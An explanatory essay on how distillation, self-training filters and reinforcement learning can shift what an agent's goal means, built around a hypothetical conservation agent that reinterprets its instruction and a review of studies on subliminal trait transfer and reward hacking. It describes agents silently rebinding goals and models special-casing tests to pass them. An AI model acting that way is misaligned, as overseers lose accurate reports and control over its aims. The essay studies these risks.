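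The procedure is very close to what would happen to the salamander agent. The lessons were mostly ordinary, such as the rule that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. For Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a small grid and must avoid holes in the ice, Ye and colleagues removed some of the rules so that the model would have to infer them. One of the lessons they print describes the squares marked H as walls, when they are actually holes. The mistake hardly matters for play, because the player should avoid those squares either way, but it shows that a lesson can improve a model's score while miscategorizing things.

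The table shows the scores, in per cent, when Ye and colleagues picked sets of lessons at random without checking their quality. Instruction-following is a separate test of whether a model obeys checkable requests, such as a word limit.

| | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 | 6.3 |
| Lessons in the context | 77.6 | 20.2 |
| After off-policy distillation | 78.5 | 22.9 |
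| After on-policy distillation | 79.7 | 26.5 |
| Instruction-following before | 81.3 | 67.3 |
| Instruction-following, off-policy | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| Instruction-following, on-policy | 81.7 | 67.1 |

The trained models did better than the untrained ones that still had the lessons in their prompts. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra problems the students practised on. They also saved a copy of the model every two steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which probably raises the trained scores somewhat. The Frozen Lake result varied between sets of lessons by about 6 points either way. Even so, unchecked lessons clearly helped, and on-policy training did little damage to instruction-following. The instruction-following test wouldn't detect a change in values, though, because an agent that had switched from A to B would still keep to a word limit.

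Ye and colleagues scored each set of lessons by how much it helped on new problems and kept the best, which raised the final scores further, to 80.9% in mathematics and 38.3% in Frozen Lake. A conservation agency would have trouble filtering its agent's notes this way because it would first have to choose a reading. If it scored plans by the genetic variety they preserved, it would keep the notes that supported B, and if it counted surviving populations, it would keep the notes that supported A.

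The extraction stage can also turn a choice made for one job into a rule for every later one. When Ye and colleagues put raw records of earlier solutions in the context, accuracy in mathematics fell from 75.1% to 70.5%, while extracted lessons raised it to 77.4%. Developers therefore have a good reason to ask for general lessons, and in these experiments they prompted the model to write widely applicable insights and leave out details of the case. Given such a prompt, the salamander agent might write that conservation plans should protect genetic variety rather than populations, even though it made that choice for one mountain range on a tight budget.

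### Faster and more targeted versions

Ordinary context distillation needs a new training run for each document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. The title refers to LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, scaled by α, so the model uses W + αBA. The thin matrices contain far fewer numbers than W, and together they form an adapter that developers can attach or remove.

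Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on a large collection of documents with questions and answers. They used a forward KL loss to train it to produce, for each document, an adapter that made the model answer as if the document were in its context. Once trained, the hypernetwork can generate an adapter for a new document in less than a second. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, a model with the adapter but without the passage reached 82.5% of its score with the passage in context. The researchers call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates" for this method.

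This speed is a problem for the gradualist argument. All the gradient steps happened earlier, on other documents. When the salamander notes arrive, the model switches from its old weights to its new ones all at once, leaving no half-trained version to test or correct. Developers can still compare the model with and without the adapter, and remove the adapter if they dislike the result, which is harder after ordinary fine-tuning.

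Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, examined where in an answer the student learns most. In on-policy training, the teacher and student disagree strongly over the first few tokens and much less later. On a set of science questions, the average disagreement in the first quarter of an answer was 3.3 times that in the last quarter. The teacher has to continue from what the student wrote, and after a few generic words even a well-informed teacher has little to add. If the salamander student begins its plan with "each of the five populations needs its own reserve", the teacher will probably continue with that plan. Most of the pressure towards B would then fall on the few words where the student commits to a plan.

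Talaei and colleagues use this to save effort. Their student model generates the text by default, and the teacher takes over for any token where their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. On a forgetting test, this method lowered a model's average score on six general benchmarks by 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 points for Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, an on-policy method, and 6.6 for off-policy distillation. Methods like this are getting better at changing only the behavior that the notes affect. Developers want that when a discovery is sound. But the words where an agent decides what its goal now refers to are among those that the notes change most, so a more precise method would also install a bad rebinding more efficiently.

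### Giving the notes back

Leaving a notes file in the prompt after training a model on it often makes the model perform worse, though a developer may well assume it does no harm. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran on-policy context distillation in 14 combinations of models and tasks, then tested each trained model with and without the original context. In eight of the 14, the model did worse with the context than without it.

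On medical questions, for instance, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 74.8% without the context and 65.3% with it. The context turned 15.7% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The highest such figure was 41.2%, for a Qwen model in Frozen Lake, but some of those wins would have turned into losses by chance, because each game involved random choices and the model played it only once under each condition. The medical test had no such randomness. Wang and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

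They attribute the harm to the loss, which compares the teacher only with the student without the context. Training therefore doesn't control what the student does with the context, and the update can change that behaviour in any direction. To reduce the harm, they add a second loss term that penalises the student if its answers with and without the context differ. This reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 cases, and on the medical questions above the share of spoiled answers fell from 15.7% to 1.6%.

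In the salamander example, distillation sets the student's probability of A to 0.2 when the notes are absent. If the next session loads the notes as usual, the probability could just as well be 0.05 or 0.5 as 0.2. The agency can therefore learn little about how the new model behaves with the notes from tests it ran on the old model with the same notes. The extra term would make the agent more predictable by bringing the probabilities with and without the notes close to 0.2, but if B was the wrong reading, the agent would be consistently wrong.

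### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Research on subliminal learning suggests that a developer may not be able to keep the biology and remove the rebinding just by deleting every passage that mentions B from the training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted or fine-tuned a teacher model to have a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the lists. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal much more often. The same method transferred preferences for other animals and for trees, and broadly harmful behaviour. A harmful teacher could also pass on its tendencies through step-by-step reasoning about mathematics, even after the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless.

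They also proved that one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, provided both began from the same weights. A simplified version shows why. Let the shared starting weights be θ₀ and the teacher's weights θ₀ + δ. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and δ is

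δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which can't be negative. The result holds for any input, including a list of numbers, because nothing in it depends on what the input is about.

In context distillation, the teacher and student start with the same weights but have different prompts, so this proof doesn't apply directly. But many of the experiments use this setup. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, uses an ordinary model with a prompt such as "You love cats" as the teacher, and the same model without the prompt as the student. The proposed explanation is that the prompt has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar vector itself. A notes file that changed the agent's priorities might work the same way, in which case the effect would extend to text unrelated to salamanders.

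Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest for medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

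Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model. They also found far weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, where Cloud and colleagues had mostly found none. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed the trait more than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Context distillation usually uses the same model as teacher and student, which is the case where transfer is strongest.

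On-policy training doesn't prevent this transfer either. In a further experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote its own continuations of ordinary text, which they screened for animal words, and the teacher only supplied probabilities. The student still picked up the teacher's preference. Part of the mechanism is fairly clear, since a teacher with a preference for bears gives words about bears a slightly higher probability everywhere. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it.

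In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation passes on harmful tendencies, which are closer to values. They fine-tuned teachers to give harmful answers on a narrow type of task, such as medical advice, and then distilled them into students using harmless prompts. In a Llama model, the share of harmful answers was 6.7% before training and 83.3% in the teachers. Students that imitated the teachers' filtered answers reached 57.6%, and students trained on-policy on their own answers reached 67.2%. On-policy students trained on mathematics problems still reached 24.5%. In a separate test on another model, discarding the student's harmful answers before each update did not change the final rate. They conclude that the teacher determines which tendencies the student acquires and the data determine how much.

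In the same experiments, Askin and colleagues also distilled an aligned teacher into harmful students, and the students returned almost to their original behaviour. So a teacher that handles the new ontology well should pass that on too.

A student may not learn exactly the preference its teacher had. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named cats in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-haters in 39%, against 8% for the original model. The students had apparently absorbed the topic of cats but not the teacher's attitude to them. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait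 Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had.

Favourite animals and colours are simple traits, as noted in the press summary from Nature Asia, and it isn't clear how far these results extend to something like a preference between A and B. But they make it risky to assume that a concept and the attitude to it always transfer together. A consolidated salamander agent might bring up genetic variety at every opportunity and still not weigh it against populations as the teacher did. Later experiments on models trained to claim to be conscious test more directly whether training a belief also changes related preferences.

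### Checking the gradualist's conditions

The gradualist argument depends on a value signal during the shift. The salamander agent changed its categories within a session, when it received no such signal. Distillation does affect what the model pursues, because the student learns the teacher's plans as well as its facts. But the training target comes from the agent after it had settled on B. In Turner's story, the developers decided what counted as a diamond and gave rewards accordingly. Here the teacher makes that decision, which distillation can pass on but can't correct.

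Whether the old value is active during the updates depends on the practice tasks. If the student drafts conservation plans, its preference for A affects what it writes. The value is then active, as the gradualist requires, but the updates gradually overwrite it. If the tasks involve only genome analysis, the preference may hardly be active. It could still shift as a side effect, judging by the students that became more harmful while practising mathematics.

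Each training step changes the weights only slightly, at least without a hypernetwork, but the teacher has the complete new ontology from the first step. About halfway through training, the student might choose A 55% of the time and B 45%. It would be switching between two finished ways of planning, without ever having used categories that lie between them. Pope might accept this, since he thinks minds normally use several ontologies at once. But his learner keeps getting feedback on how well each ontology serves its values, while the student is trained only to match the teacher.

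The last requirement is a signal that distinguishes the intended rebinding from the alternatives. Context distillation doesn't provide one, because swapping A and B doesn't change its loss.

A gradualist could answer that the teacher's choice wasn't arbitrary, because it came from weights shaped by years of ordinary training. If those weights contain good values, the agent should usually reinterpret its goals well, and distillation will then preserve the result. This hope is reasonable, and the aligned teachers in Askin and colleagues' experiments give it some support. But it now depends on how well models reinterpret their goals while they reason, and no longer on small training steps.

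Developers can also supply the missing information themselves. If the agency learns about the continuum, it can tell the agent that it wants every population kept alive, and the developers can add that sentence to the notes before they distil. The teacher might then choose A with probability 0.95, and the same loss would train the student to match it just as closely. But someone at the agency first has to read the notes closely enough to see that the agent has chosen a new meaning for its instruction.

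## What do self-taught reasoning loops keep, and what do they discard?

Reading an agent's notes takes time, so many developers would rather test its results automatically. In a self-taught reasoning loop, the model writes out its reasoning on many tasks, a filter keeps the attempts that end in a right answer, and the developers train the model on those and repeat the process. The filter could provide a safeguard that context distillation lacks, since distillation copies whatever the teacher would do, but whether it protects the meaning of an old goal depends on what it measures.

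### The original loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the method for language models (the name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner). Models already did better on hard questions when they wrote out their steps, but people had to write the training examples by hand. Zelikman and colleagues needed only about ten worked examples, plus a large set of questions with known answers. Each round went like this:

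1. The model reads the worked examples and a question, then writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program keeps the attempt if the answer is right.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
4. The program deletes the hint from the successful retries, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
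5. The developers fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and use the result to write the next round's reasoning.

They went back to the original model each time to avoid overfitting, and repeated the rounds until the scores stopped improving.

The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after training on the answers alone. After training with the loop, it scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger that was trained on the answers. On sums of up to five digits, it reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written steps. On school mathematics problems, it scored only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% after training on the answers alone.

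Some of the reasoning that passed the filter was bad. A random guess on a question with five choices is right one time in five, and some attempts just asserted that the chosen answer had the property the question asked for. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's sampling more random to collect more right answers, more of those answers came from wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written steps became meaningless and the model stopped improving. They call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem, especially for questions with only two possible answers. If the conservation agency checked only whether a plan kept all five salamander populations, it would approve many plans that were poorly reasoned.

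### From board games to current training

Training a model on the results of a search is an older idea than STaR. Anthony, Tian and Barber named it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), and tried it on the board game Hex. A slow tree search looks ahead through possible moves and finds better ones than a neural network would pick without searching. The network learns to imitate the search, and then guides the next search better. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) says that AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, works the same way.

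The rules of chess determine who has won, whatever concepts the network uses to describe the board, so AlphaZero could develop its own concepts without risk to its training goal. A conservation agent has no such measure of success unless somebody builds one, and that person has to decide what counts as success.

By 2025, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers had become the standard way to improve a model's reasoning. It uses failed attempts as well as successful ones, and usually updates the model after every small batch. Filtered fine-tuning, or rejection sampling, is still a step in many training pipelines. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as widely used and poorly documented. In the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), for example, a round of rejection sampling between two phases of reinforcement learning raised the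 average mathematics score from 60.37 to 62.24.

Researchers disagree about how far filtering alone can go. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that it came surprisingly close to more elaborate methods. Chaudhry's *Is it RL or Data* (2026) found a larger gap on procedural counting problems. Reinforcement learning brought a small model to 77.8%, while one round of filtering left it at 66.9%, about where it had started. Three rounds, each sampling from the latest version of the model, reached 70.1%. These results cover only one model and one family of tasks, but the two methods seem to differ most when the filter runs only once, on text from the original model.

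In Chaudhry's data, 34 of a set of 100 training problems were hard for the model. These supplied only 595 of the 7,961 attempts that passed the filter, so the model trained mostly on problems it could already solve. This could matter for the salamanders, because reading A (keep every population) and reading B (maximise genetic variety) lead to different plans mainly when money is tight, which is also when few plans would pass. The kept text would then contain little practice on the cases where the choice of reading matters.

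### How success selects a reading

Suppose the agency has its agent draft thousands of plans. A plan passes if it stays within budget and a computer model predicts that every population it funds will survive for fifty years. At first, 10% of the reasoning traces (the written reasoning and the plan) use B and the rest use A. Type A plans spread the money over five populations, which often leaves some of them short, so 50% pass. Type B plans concentrate the money, and 80% pass.

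Out of 1,000 traces, 900 use A and 450 of those pass, while 100 use B and 80 of those pass. So B makes up 80 of the 530 kept traces, or about 15%. If training makes the model reproduce exactly this mixture, the next round starts at 15%. In general, let p_k be the share of B after k rounds, and let a and b be the pass rates of A and B. Then

p_(k+1) / (1 − p_(k+1)) = (b/a) · p_k / (1 − p_k).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of B by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach about 1.17 to 1 after five rounds, a share of 54%.

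This calculation doesn't include the agency's wishes. B spreads because it is easier to fund, and it would spread just as fast even if the agency would be horrified to lose a population. If the two pass rates are equal, b/a = 1 and the shares stay at 10% and 90% however many rounds the developers run, apart from random variation in sampling. This kind of filter can favor one of two ontologies, or one of two readings of a goal, only if that one succeeds more often.

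Traces that argue for B may succeed more often for reasons unrelated to B. A filter might ignore the plans and check only the agent's predictions about new genome samples. The agent should predict better in traces where it treats the salamanders as a continuum than in traces where it still uses five species. If it also happens to argue for B in most of the continuum traces, while many of the traces where it argues for A still use the old species, then B will spread along with the continuum view. The filter could therefore change what the agent protects, even though it tests only the biology. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, where a useless gene variant becomes common because it sits next to a useful one.

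The example simplifies in several ways. Real traces can mix the two readings or switch between them halfway. The pass rates would also shift, because the filter selects the best plans of each type, and A might catch up as the model learned to budget. The most doubtful assumption is that training reproduces the kept mixture exactly. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption in a mathematical analysis of the loop. It proves that if the model starts out better than chance, faulty steps that happen to reach right answers become rarer over the rounds. But the proof also assumes that each question has one correct chain of reasoning, which is reasonable for addition but much less so for deciding what "protect every species" should mean when no species exist.

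Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reach a similarly hopeful result for a common reinforcement learning method. They assume that sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning, and show that rewarding only the answers then makes sound reasoning more common. This seems to hold in mathematics, where they had another model check the reasoning and found that the trained model reasoned correctly more often than the original. But the proof uses only the difference between the two success rates, so it applies to any two kinds of reasoning. The reward favours whichever kind reaches right answers more often, and favours neither if the rates are equal.

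In practice, a round of training may move the model only part of the way. Suppose each round starts again from the original model, as in STaR, and moves the share of B only halfway from 10% to its share among the kept traces. B then levels off at about 18%:

| Rounds | Share of B, exact refit | Share of B, halfway from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 13% |
| 2 | 22% | 14% |
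| 3 | 31% | 16% |
| 5 | 54% | 17% |
| 10 | 92% | 18% |

Experiments with different solution formats fit this picture fairly well. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematics solutions in several formats, including two styles of code and ordinary prose. When they then rewarded right answers, a single format usually took over during the first pass through the training questions. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code style and 28% in the other, but ended up writing almost entirely in the second.

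The winner was usually the format with the highest accuracy at the start, but what the model saw in pretraining mattered too. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first code style in pretraining, that style won even though it was less accurate, and the model's overall score fell. Under expert iteration, the preferred format became only slightly more common. They suspect this was because their version went back to the original model each round.

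A loop can also lose the variety needed to correct itself. *B-STaR* (2024) reports that a model's ability to explore different solutions declines rapidly over rounds of self-training. In the exact version of the salamander example, only 8% of the traces would use A after ten rounds. If the agency then noticed the mistake and changed the filter, it would have few traces left for rebuilding the old reading.

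### Testing the update instead of the answer

STaR keeps the attempts that reached the right answer. SEAL, a more ambitious design described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), keeps the training texts that improved the model trained on them. It has an inner loop and an outer loop.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", a text for its own training, such as a list of the passage's implications. A program fine-tunes the model on that text using a small adapter, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it again. In the outer loop, the program keeps the self-edit that led to the best score and trains the model to write more like it. Zweiger and colleagues first tried standard reinforcement learning for the outer loop, but it was unstable, so they used filtered fine-tuning.

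One round used 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three test runs per self-edit, for a total of 750 small training runs. These took about six hours on two high-end processors. After two rounds, a model with 7 billion weights wrote better training texts for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 had written for it. The table shows the share of questions the 7-billion-weight model answered correctly without the passage, after training on one passage at a time or on 200 passages together.

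| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own text, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In a second experiment, a smaller model worked on visual puzzles with coloured grids and chose the settings for its own training, such as the learning rate and which altered copies of the examples to add. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its choices led to a right answer, compared with 20% before. This result is less informative because the researchers used only eight test puzzles, all picked because the model could solve them with good settings. The model solved all eight with settings chosen by people.

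SEAL also causes models to forget earlier material. Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Its scores on those passages declined gradually but never collapsed completely. Nothing in the reward encouraged the model to retain earlier knowledge, and the researchers suggest adding a penalty for losses on earlier tasks. Even that would protect only what somebody had written a test for, so a leaning towards A, built up over years of training, could fade without lowering any score.

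The agency would face the same problem with the questions. Every passage in these experiments came with questions and reference answers. If the agency asked how genes vary along the mountain range, a self-edit that also recommended protecting variety over populations would score the same as one that didn't. The filter would neither favour nor remove the recommendation, as with B when pass rates are equal. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write its own test questions where no reference answers exist. The model would then choose both what to learn and how to check that it had learned it.

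### Training on honest answers and getting a cheat

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test in a way that defeats its purpose. The experiment used a filter about as good as one that recognises and rejects every plan of type B, which a developer might hope would solve all this.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming tasks, each with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by making a special exception for the wrong one. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required an exception, and 28% of its solutions made one. The researchers then sampled ten solutions for each task and kept only honest ones. A second model checked them and the researchers reviewed many by hand, leaving 146 examples.

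They next trained GPT-4o-mini on these honest solutions with the system prompt deleted. On new tasks of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than the baseline. When they left the prompt in place during training, it cheated less, as expected.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that one was wrong. In one trace, the model considered adding a workaround for the wrong test, then wrote the correct function. These thoughts were a response to the prompt's instruction, but training without the prompt teaches the model to have them unprompted, and apparently it sometimes acts on them.

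Subliminal learning could explain part of the effect. It is usually weak between different models, so the researchers tested this explanation by training other models on the same examples. Afterwards, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did after training with the prompt left in, so the models must have learned some of the tendency from the readable reasoning. Several readers asked what would happen if the researchers trained on the code alone. One predicted the effect would mostly vanish, and the researchers agreed the test would be valuable.

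Alex Turner, who wrote the diamond story, supervised the work. He sees the result as support for his view that rewards strengthen the computations that led to them. The same mechanism protects the diamond shard in his story, but here it strengthened a bad habit even though every final answer was good. One reader pointed out that training on a trace clearly makes that line of written reasoning more likely, but it is less certain that it strengthens the same internal computation, because gradient descent favours the easiest way of producing the text. Even if training only makes the written reasoning more likely, a filter that keeps traces with good final answers can still reinforce bad habits.

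A right answer can also be weak evidence that the reasoning before it mattered. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found tasks on which cutting a trained model's reasoning short hardly changed its answers. On such tasks, the filter keeps reasoning that had little effect on the answer, and the model learns to imitate it. Most real filters are also worse than the one in the honest-code experiment. Wang (2026) used a small test environment called Countdown-Code to study what happens when a filter lets some cheating through, and found that models can learn to cheat even when only a small fraction of the training examples contain cheating.

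The comparison applies quite directly to the salamander agent, which writes its traces with the notes file open, and that file contains arguments for B. Suppose the agency keeps only the traces whose plans protect all five populations, and the developers train the next version on them with the notes removed. Some of those traces would contain a long argument that only genetic variety matters, followed by a plan of type A, written because the agency had asked for one. The next version might learn the argument along with the plan, and follow the argument when nobody reminded it. This is a guess based on one coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it, and the researchers don't think the effect explains why leading models cheat today.

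### What a filter can do for the old value

A filter has an advantage over plain distillation because developers can build their own judgement into it. If the agency knows about both readings, it can reject every plan that abandons a population. B's pass rate is then zero, and an exact refit removes B in one round. This gives training a value signal that separates the intended rebinding from its rival. But the agency can build such a filter only after noticing the ambiguity, and the filter works only where the two readings produce different plans.

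STaR's hints are another way to put the agency's choice into the training text. The developers could give the agent a plan that protects all five populations and have it write reasoning that starts from the continuum and arrives at that plan. The agent would then practise applying the old value in the new ontology, as a gradualist would want. But some of its reasoning might go back to assuming five species, or invent a weak excuse for the plan, and the filter would accept that reasoning too.

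The budget filter gives A much less support. Gradient descent uses only the traces that pass, so failed plans of type A drop out of the training text without being corrected. In the exact version of the example, A guides 85% of the traces in the first round of training and 46% in the fifth. The old value is therefore active in fewer and fewer of the updates, just when it would need to adapt.

The table shows how often the agent uses B, which rises gradually from 10% to 15% to 22%. These aren't the small steps that the gradualist argument needs, because the new ontology itself is complete from the start, as in distillation. The slow rise does give people time to notice. If someone at the agency read a hundred of the traces kept in the first round, about fifteen would follow B.

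## What does reinforcement learning on agent trajectories reinforce?

Unlike filtering, which discards failed plans, reinforcement learning also trains on them and makes whatever the agent wrote in them less likely. It has become the main way to train agents for long tasks. The record of such a task can include pages of reasoning and notes, but it usually gets a single score at the end. The standard method applies that score to everything the agent wrote, including any passage where it decided what its goal meant.

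### From one score to every token

A trajectory, τ, is the full record of an agent's work on one task. The agent writes some text, the environment returns something (a file, a search result, an error message), and the agent writes again. *GEAR* (2026) describes the usual method, in which training adjusts the probabilities of the agent's own reasoning, tool calls and final answer. Text from the environment stays in the context and influences what the agent writes next, but the loss excludes it.

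Write y_t for the t-th token the agent wrote, and h_t for everything in its context at that moment. Developers want to raise the expected reward J(θ) = E[R(τ)]. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's token probabilities and the environment's responses. Since ∇P = P ∇log P for any probability P, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum, the gradient splits into one term per token. The environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on the weights, which leaves the policy gradient:

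∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | h_t) ].

In practice, the agent does the task, and the program then makes every token it wrote more likely in proportion to the final score.

If all the scores are positive, this pushes every trajectory up, the better ones harder. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the updates less noisy and leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and an equal push on every outcome cancels out. An older method trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average score of several attempts at the same task instead:

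1. The model attempts the task G times.
2. A grader gives each attempt a reward r_i.
3. The program computes the advantage of each attempt, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, over the group.
4. It applies A_i to every token the agent wrote in attempt i. Tokens from above-average attempts become more likely, and tokens from below-average attempts become less likely.

The full objective, given in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also limits how far one batch can move the model. It uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has moved by more than a set margin (often about 20%) in the favoured direction, the batch stops pushing the token's probability further.

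Suppose the conservation agency's agent drafts four plans for the salamanders, and each plan gets a reward of 1 if its budget holds up and 0 otherwise. Reading A still means keeping every population, and reading B means maximising genetic variety.

| Attempt | Reading | What happened | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | The budget holds up | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | A | The budget holds up | 1 | +1 |
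| 3 | A | The agent makes an arithmetic slip | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | A | The agent forgets the cost of fencing | 0 | −1 |

In attempt 1, the agent writes that the agency must have cared about variety all along. That sentence gets +1, as does the careful arithmetic that made the plan pass. In attempts 3 and 4, the sentences that commit the agent to all five populations get −1, even though the plans failed for other reasons, a slip and some fencing. On balance, this group of attempts pushes A down and B up.

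Over many groups, the pushes from these accidents roughly cancel if the agent makes as many slips under B as under A. Any systematic difference in score between the two readings remains, whatever causes it.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) confirms that GRPO gives every token of a trajectory the same signal, and *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) notes that existing methods for agents don't separate reasoning from actions when they assign credit. According to *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a common way of averaging the loss can also give two steps with equal credit very different effects just because one is longer. A two-page argument for B could therefore affect training more than the line of the plan it led to.

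Training can also reinforce the agent's own notes. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that writes a summary of its progress and continues from that, so that it can work for longer than its context window allows. Cursor applies the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries. This makes summaries that led to good results more likely and those that lost important information less likely. The method produced fewer errors than a separate prompt for summarising. But if the salamander agent's summary replaced "protect every species" with "preserve genetic variety" and the final plan passed, training would make that rewording more likely.

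A notes file from an earlier session, by contrast, enters the context as outside text, and the training program leaves it out of the loss. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model what to do when it has the notes, but doesn't directly teach it to produce them. The discovery gets direct credit only if the agent restates it while reasoning.

Researchers have developed finer ways to assign credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes VinePPO, which stops partway through an answer, has the model finish the answer several times from there, and takes the average score as the value of that point. The agency could do this just before and just after the sentence where its agent adopts B. This would remove most of the luck and show how much that sentence raised the expected score. The agency would then know more precisely whether B raises the score, but not whether B is what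 it wanted.

### When the reward pulls a value back

The size of the push is easy to calculate if we reduce the agent to one choice. Let p = σ(s) be the probability that it acts on A, where s is the logit, the number that training moves. Let R_A and R_B be the average rewards for acting on each reading. The expected reward is J = p R_A + (1 − p) R_B, and since dp/ds = p(1 − p),

dJ/ds = p(1 − p)(R_A − R_B).

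| Case | p | R_A − R_B | Gradient on A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings score the same | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B scores 0.2 higher | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.018 |
| The earlier budget test (A passes 50%, B 80%) | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.027 |
| A scores 0.2 higher | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.018 |
| A scores 0.2 higher, but the agent hardly ever uses it | 0.01 | +0.2 | +0.002 |

In the first case, the average push is zero. In real training, p would still drift at random because each batch contains only a few attempts, and nothing would bring it back. In the second case, if each step adds exactly this gradient to s, the agent's chance of choosing A falls from 90% to 50% in about 66 steps. The old value recovers only if the reward favours A. Even then, as the last row shows, recovery is very slow once the agent has almost stopped trying A, because training can't reinforce plans the agent doesn't write.

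In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner's reward was defined in terms of the intended object, so the difference in the formula had the right sign in every comparison the developers thought to include. The agency would need a grader that counts surviving populations.

It might have one by accident. Suppose the grader was written before the survey, still lists the five old species names, and scores a plan by the share of those names it covers. A type A plan covers all five and a type B plan covers three, so R_A − R_B is 0.4 and the gradient is +0.036. This is encouraging for a gradualist, because a reward stated in the old categories can keep pulling the agent towards the old value after the agent has abandoned those categories, as long as someone outside the agent still computes the reward. But the grader would favour A even if the agency would have preferred B once it heard about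 the continuum. It would also stop helping as soon as somebody updated it to match the agent's new view of the salamanders.

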